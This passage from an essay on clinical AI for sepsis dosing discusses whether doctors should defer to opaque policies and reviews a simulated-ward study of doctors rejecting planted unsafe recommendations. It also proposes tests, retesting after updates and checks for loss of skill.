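Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) raise two other objections in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*. First, a recommended course of chemotherapy may contain a judgement about how much pain is worth bearing for a longer life, and neither doctor nor patient can find that judgement in an opaque program. Second, a reliable program can become unreliable. In their example, a program learns that patients from a postal district with a toxic factory tend to have severe cancer. If the factory closes five years later and the extra risk disappears, the program may keep overestimating the severity of cancers in that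 district and lead to unnecessary surgery. A doctor who knew that the program used the postal district could have suspected this.

Durán and Jongsma doubt that explanations would help as much as their opponents hope. A second program that explains the first is usually opaque too, so a doctor has no more reason to trust its chart than to trust the recommended dose. But Durán and Jongsma also describe transparency as necessary for establishing reliability, and Véliz and colleagues reasonably ask how that fits with the rest of the argument.

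The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Durán and Jongsma hold that reliability justifies believing a result, and that justified belief is necessary but not sufficient for acting on it. Suppose a reliable program warns that a premature baby is likely to develop sepsis. One doctor might give antibiotics at once to be safe, while another might wait for symptoms to spare the baby the side effects. Both believe the warning, and the program's accuracy doesn't determine which of them is right. A dosing policy hides this choice, because its designers already weighed the outcomes when they defined the reward.

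### Advice that most experts would reject

The dispute matters most when a policy recommends something experienced doctors would not do. Such advice may be an error or the improvement that justified buying the software. *The Deception of Certainty* treats this conflict as a worst case when nobody can validate the system's output.

The argument for deferring is partly arithmetic. Suppose a policy chooses the better of two treatments 80 per cent of the time, a doctor does so 60 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 100 cases they disagree 44 times, and the policy is right in 32 of those. If the doctor overrides the policy whenever they disagree, she gets 60 cases right instead of the 80 she would get by following it.

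She can still improve on the policy if she overrides it selectively. Suppose that in 10 of the 44 disagreements she has specific information that the software lacks, and that she is right in eight of them. If she overrides only in those 10 cases, the total rises from 80 to 86. This depends on whether she can distinguish a specific reason from a general feeling that the dose looks wrong.

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, proposes a rule of this kind for systems with a proven advantage over their users. Some philosophers think that such an authority's verdict should replace a person's own reasons altogether. Lange would have her weigh it together with her own reasons and defer by default, unless one of four conditions holds:

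- The question falls outside the area in which the system has been validated.
- There are signs that the system is biased or keeps making the same mistake.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- She has reasons of her own that the system probably did not consider.

Two of these conditions need a strict reading when the advice may be better than current practice. A senior colleague who dislikes an unusual dose is not "comparably reliable" if the policy has done better than senior doctors in a trial. Berz considers sending disagreements to a second doctor, who would add knowledge of the context, but a second doctor trained in the same practice may reject the same good advice. Swelling that nobody has entered in the record is a reason the software overlooked, but "we don't usually do this" is not, because the software learned from records of what doctors usually do.

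No sepsis policy yet qualifies for this default. No randomised trial supports the AI Clinician, it has no history of successful use, and Lange himself expects few current systems to qualify. For now, a doctor should follow a recommendation for an unusual sepsis dose only if her own assessment supports it.

Neither side of the dispute addresses a difficulty that arises when a policy covers a series of decisions. A trial in which doctors followed the whole policy would not show how patients do when a doctor follows only part of it. So even a doctor who accepts that reliability is enough must know whether the conditions under which the policy proved reliable will hold for her patient.

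### A minimum for linked decisions

The person with final authority needs to know five things, each of which prevents a particular failure. She does not need to know how the policy calculated a dose.

A doctor should be able to name the outcome the policy was built to improve and at least one that it ignores. Otherwise, she may give a patient a treatment chosen for a goal he doesn't share. A patient who fears disability more than death might refuse a dose chosen only to maximise survival, but a doctor who assumed that "best" meant best for him would not think to ask.

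**The doctor should know when the software does not apply.** That means knowing which patients the developers excluded, which treatments the software cannot represent and which facts never reach it. This knowledge protects patients who resemble the policy's patients only on paper, such as the man with the lung tumour whom the rebuilt AI Clinician expected to survive. Durán and Jongsma also want clinicians to know the limits of the models they rely on, but do not require them to know how the algorithm works.

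She should know **what the system will probably advise next**. Otherwise she may start a course of treatment that she would refuse to finish, which can be worse than never starting it. She can't predict the noon dose exactly, because it depends on how the patient responds, but she should be able to say something like "if the pressure recovers, it will advise cutting the vasopressor, and if not, it will advise the highest dose band".

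An algorithm's recommendation can depend on assumptions about what people will do. A well-known program for predicting deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as low-risk. The records supported this because hospitals had sent such patients straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment saved many of them. A hospital that used the prediction to send them home would have removed the care that made it true. A dosing policy relies on similar assumptions about nursing, other drugs and what the next doctor will do.

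A series of recommendations can go wrong even if no single step looks alarming. Suppose a doctor follows recommendations to raise a patient's vasopressor dose by one band at eight, noon and four, but the patient's blood pressure barely responds. Each increase looks modest, so a doctor who judges only the latest one may never object. If the doctor had decided at eight what response to expect by noon, she would have known to look for another cause, such as bleeding, when that response didn't come.

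A doctor with two minutes per patient can learn the aim, the limits and most of the assumptions before her shift, since she won't have time to go through the whole list with each patient. At the bedside she then has to consider only the likely next step and the point at which she would stop, and the screen can help with both.

A more serious objection is that the list is too short. A doctor could know all five things and still approve a wrong dose because of a flaw in the policy, such as a recommendation based on only six past patients. More teaching would rarely help her find such a flaw at the bedside, so the hospital has to look for these errors before it installs the software.

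### A simulated ward with 38 doctors

The best evidence on whether doctors catch unsafe sepsis doses is the simulated-ward study by Festor and colleagues. They recruited 38 intensive care doctors, about half with less than five years' experience in the speciality. Each doctor entered a room with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by one of the researchers, and dealt with six patients in turn, for a total of 228 cases. The doctors knew that the AI tool had done well on past records and had not been tried on current patients, but not that the researchers had written all its advice.

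Each doctor received four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones. The unsafe ones were extreme, such as a large increase in vasopressor for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves whose blood pressure was already high. The first recommendation was always safe, so that the doctor would start with some trust in the tool. After deciding on the final doses, the doctor said whether she would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out automatically.

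| | Unsafe advice (76 cases) | Safe advice (152 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor would stop it | 83% | 29% |
| Doctor would stop it or asked for a senior opinion | 92% | not reported |
| Doctor asked for a senior opinion after seeing it | 57% | 36% |

The doctors clearly distinguished the two kinds of advice, but they did not reject about 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations, and in about six of those cases they did not ask for help. The 92 per cent rejection rate in the study's abstract includes doctors who only asked for a second opinion. Festor and colleagues think a senior doctor would most likely have rejected the advice in those cases. On a night shift with no senior doctor free, the 83 per cent that doctors rejected on their own is the safer figure to plan with.

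Junior doctors asked for a second opinion in 70 per cent of cases and senior doctors in 28 per cent. The two groups showed no statistically clear difference in how often they stopped unsafe advice. In one of each doctor's two unsafe cases, the nurse then tried up to three times, following a script, to talk the doctor out of stopping the advice. Two doctors, both junior, gave in and accepted an unsafe dose.

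The screen offered four explanations: how much better the policy rated its dose than the alternatives, the predicted change in the short-term risk of death, the five most important readings, and the three past patients who had most influenced the advice. The 19 doctors whose eye-tracking glasses worked looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, with an average of 960 fixations compared with 700. But they did not look significantly more at the explanations, and they did not go back to the chart, the monitor or the patient to find out what was wrong.

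Perhaps they had no need to, because a doctor who has just examined a patient can recognise an absurd dose at once. Even so, the result contrasts with what clinicians ask for. In *AI Perceptions, Professional Identity, and AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, Moldt, Festl-Wietek and colleagues (2026) gave 68 clinicians written cases. In one, set in intensive care, an AI system recommended a treatment that departed from clinical guidelines. The 24 clinicians who read that case rated their agreement with putting explanation before trust at 4.0 out of 5 on average, and with putting trust before explanation at 2.4. These are stated attitudes in a small sample, so a hospital that wants to know whether its doctors use explanations has to watch them work.

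Festor and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Errors on a real ward may be smaller and harder to spot than the extreme ones in the study. The doctors had no time pressure and no other patients waiting, which probably helped them. *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* describes a pathology study in which trained experts under time pressure abandoned their own correct assessments for wrong AI advice. Each simulated patient in Festor's study also needed only one decision, so the study cannot show whether doctors notice when a series of decisions is going wrong.

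Another limit is the definition of "unsafe". The researchers designed the unsafe doses to seem inappropriate to most clinicians, and an independent panel of specialists checked them. This was a sensible way to define an error when nobody knows the best dose, but a policy that improved on current practice would also recommend some doses that most clinicians found inappropriate. The 83 per cent therefore measures how well doctors reject doses their colleagues would reject, and does not show that they could tell whether a departure from current practice was harmful or helpful.

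### When unsafe advice is rare

In the study, one in three recommendations was unsafe. A usable policy would have to produce far fewer unsafe recommendations, so the same stopping rates would mean something different. The table applies these rates to 1,000 recommendations.

| Unsafe recommendations | Unsafe ones stopped | Safe ones stopped | Share of stops that were needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 166 | 232 | 2 in 5 |
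| 20 | 17 | 284 | 1 in 18 |
| 5 | 4 | 289 | 1 in 70 |

With 20 unsafe recommendations in 1,000, doctors would stop about 17 of them and let three through, but they would also stop about 284 safe ones. Refusing a safe dose wastes only a little time if the doctor's own dose is equally good, but the patient gets worse treatment if the policy's dose was better. The stops do more good than harm only if stopping an unsafe dose prevents, on average, more than 17 times as much harm as refusing a safe one causes (284 ÷ 16.6). Stopping an extreme vasopressor dose could easily prevent that much harm, but stopping a slightly excessive amount of fluid might not.

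Second opinions have a similar drawback. If doctors asked for one after 36 per cent of safe recommendations, as in the study, senior colleagues would get about 350 requests for every 1,000 recommendations. The software would not cause most of these requests, since doctors had wanted help in 40 per cent of cases before they saw any advice. Few wards could meet that demand, so a hospital should not count on second opinions to catch errors that doctors miss.

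The real rates would probably differ. Doctors who see one unsafe dose in 50 may become less watchful than doctors who see one in three, and they may also learn to stop fewer safe doses. A hospital has to measure both rates under conditions close to its own.

### Designing the test

A test should cover each part of the minimum and make the doctor apply what she knows, because reciting it is easier. The following tasks would suit sepsis dosing. They combine methods from the studies described above, but nobody is known to have tried them together.

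| What she must know | Task | A failing answer |
|---|---|---|
| The aim | Two patients have identical readings, but one has asked doctors to avoid disability even at some risk to life | She treats the advice as equally suitable for both |
| The limits | One patient received a diuretic two hours ago | She accepts the software's view that his kidneys are recovering |
| The next advice | She forecasts the noon recommendation if blood pressure rises, and again if it falls | She gives the same forecast for both when the policy would not |
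| The assumptions | The recommended first dose works only with a second drug, which the night doctor will not give | She starts it without agreeing a plan with him |
| The stopping point | A patient gets slowly worse over four steps of plausible advice | She is still following the policy at the fourth step |

A doctor can score well on the *prediction tasks* in the third row by always predicting "no vasopressor". The examiners should therefore choose mainly cases in which the obvious guess is wrong, and compare her score with the score she would get by guessing.

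For *planted errors*, the examiners mix unsafe recommendations with safe ones. They record both the unsafe ones a doctor accepts and the safe ones the doctor refuses, since a doctor who refuses everything will catch every error. Festor and colleagues suggest that researchers define unsafe doses by asking a panel of specialists or by considering which decisions could make the doctor legally liable. The errors should vary in size, and a single average would hide it if a doctor notices a dose four times too high but misses one that is 50% too high. They should also vary in kind, and include a faulty blood result and a patient the policy was never meant for. The test should use a simulator or old records, because nobody should plant a dangerous dose in the advice for a real patient.

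Once a trial has shown that some unusual recommendations help patients, examiners should include those in the test too, and mark a doctor wrong for refusing one without a reason specific to the patient. Otherwise the test would train doctors to reject whatever looks unfamiliar. *Physicians' required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings*, a 2025 systematic review, mentions a proposal to train doctors in handling disagreements with AI, and these cases would give them practice.

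Suppose a hospital wants 95 per cent confidence that a doctor catches at least 95 per cent of unsafe recommendations. If her true rate were exactly 95 per cent, the chance that she would catch n in a row would be 0.95ⁿ. This first falls below 5 per cent when n is 59, so the test needs 59 planted errors, and she has to catch them all. The next table gives the number for other standards.

| Catch rate to be shown | Unsafe cases needed with no miss | Chance that a doctor who catches 99% would pass |
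|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 87% |
| 90% | 29 | 75% |
| 95% | 59 | 55% |
| 99% | 299 | 5% |

The last column shows how harsh such a test is. A doctor who catches 99 per cent of unsafe advice would still fail the 59-case version almost half the time. Allowing one miss makes the test fairer but raises the number of cases needed to 93.

The test is also long. If one case in three is unsafe, as in the simulated ward, a test with 59 unsafe cases needs 177 cases in all. Festor and colleagues allowed about seven minutes per case, so one doctor would need more than 20 hours. A hospital could shorten the cases or spread them over a year. It could also accept a lower standard for each doctor, such as 80 per cent, and be open about what that means for patients.

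If 30 doctors on a ward are each tested with two planted errors, pooling their results gives 60 cases. The pooled score is useful for deciding whether the ward is ready for the software. It cannot show that the doctor on duty tonight is ready, because it describes the average doctor and can hide one who misses both errors.

Multi-step cases are the hardest to build. Festor and colleagues gave each patient a single decision because further steps would have multiplied the possible scenarios. If a doctor can accept, adjust or refuse at each of four steps, one patient has 81 possible courses of treatment. Examiners can reduce this to nine by letting the case branch at only two steps and fixing the other two. They should mark the whole course, because a doctor can make two choices that are each defensible but do not make sense together.

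Some test cases should include interruptions, a full ward and a colleague who urges the doctor to accept the recommendation. A doctor who passes the test in a quiet room has shown that she understands the policy, but she may not have time to use that understanding on a busy night.

### Testing again after an update

Véliz and colleagues point out that aspirin works the same way from year to year, whereas many algorithms change as they receive new data. A doctor's knowledge of a policy can therefore go out of date without her noticing.

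Outdated knowledge can be worse than none. Suppose one version of a policy recommended too much vasopressor for mildly ill patients, and the doctors on a ward learned to halve the recommended dose. If the developers then correct the fault, doctors who keep halving the dose will give too little, and their records will look the same as when halving it protected patients.

After an update, the hospital can limit the retest to patient states in which the old and new versions recommend different doses, and ask each doctor to forecast the new advice in a sample of them. If the developers have changed the reward, the list of treatments or the patients the policy is meant for, doctors should also repeat the tasks on the policy's aim and limits. They should repeat those tasks too if the software stays the same but the ward changes, for example when the ward starts to admit patients after heart surgery.

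### Losing the skill to disagree

Someone who relies on good advice for long enough may lose the ability to recognise bad advice. Lange argues that his rule reduces this danger, because a doctor who must watch for reasons not to defer stays involved in the decision. This is plausible, but he offers no measurements, and a doctor who finds a reason to object only once a month may get little practice.

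The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported on 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight suspicious growths. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of patients in the three months before the centres introduced it and in 22.4 per cent in the three months after.

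Critics replied that the study compared two periods and did not assign doctors or patients at random, so something else may have changed. The number of examinations in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, and tired doctors may have missed more. The patients may have differed too. The result is a reason to check for loss of skill, but it does not establish that AI caused one. Spotting a growth on a screen is a different skill from choosing a dose, and the two may fade at different rates.

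Specialists disagree about which doses are correct for sepsis, so a hospital can't measure doctors' skill by counting correct doses. It can check whether they still notice problems with clear answers, such as fluid overload, a spoiled blood sample or bleeding. Each doctor should work through a set of such cases without advice before the software arrives, and similar sets afterwards. If the Polish decline was real, it appeared within three months, so an annual check would come too late.

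Regular practice without the software may help doctors keep the skill. A ward could turn off the advice for one shift in ten, or have doctors choose a dose before they see the advice. Nobody has shown how much practice is enough. If a doctor scores lower without the advice than she did before the software arrived, the hospital should have a second doctor confirm her dosing decisions until her score recovers.
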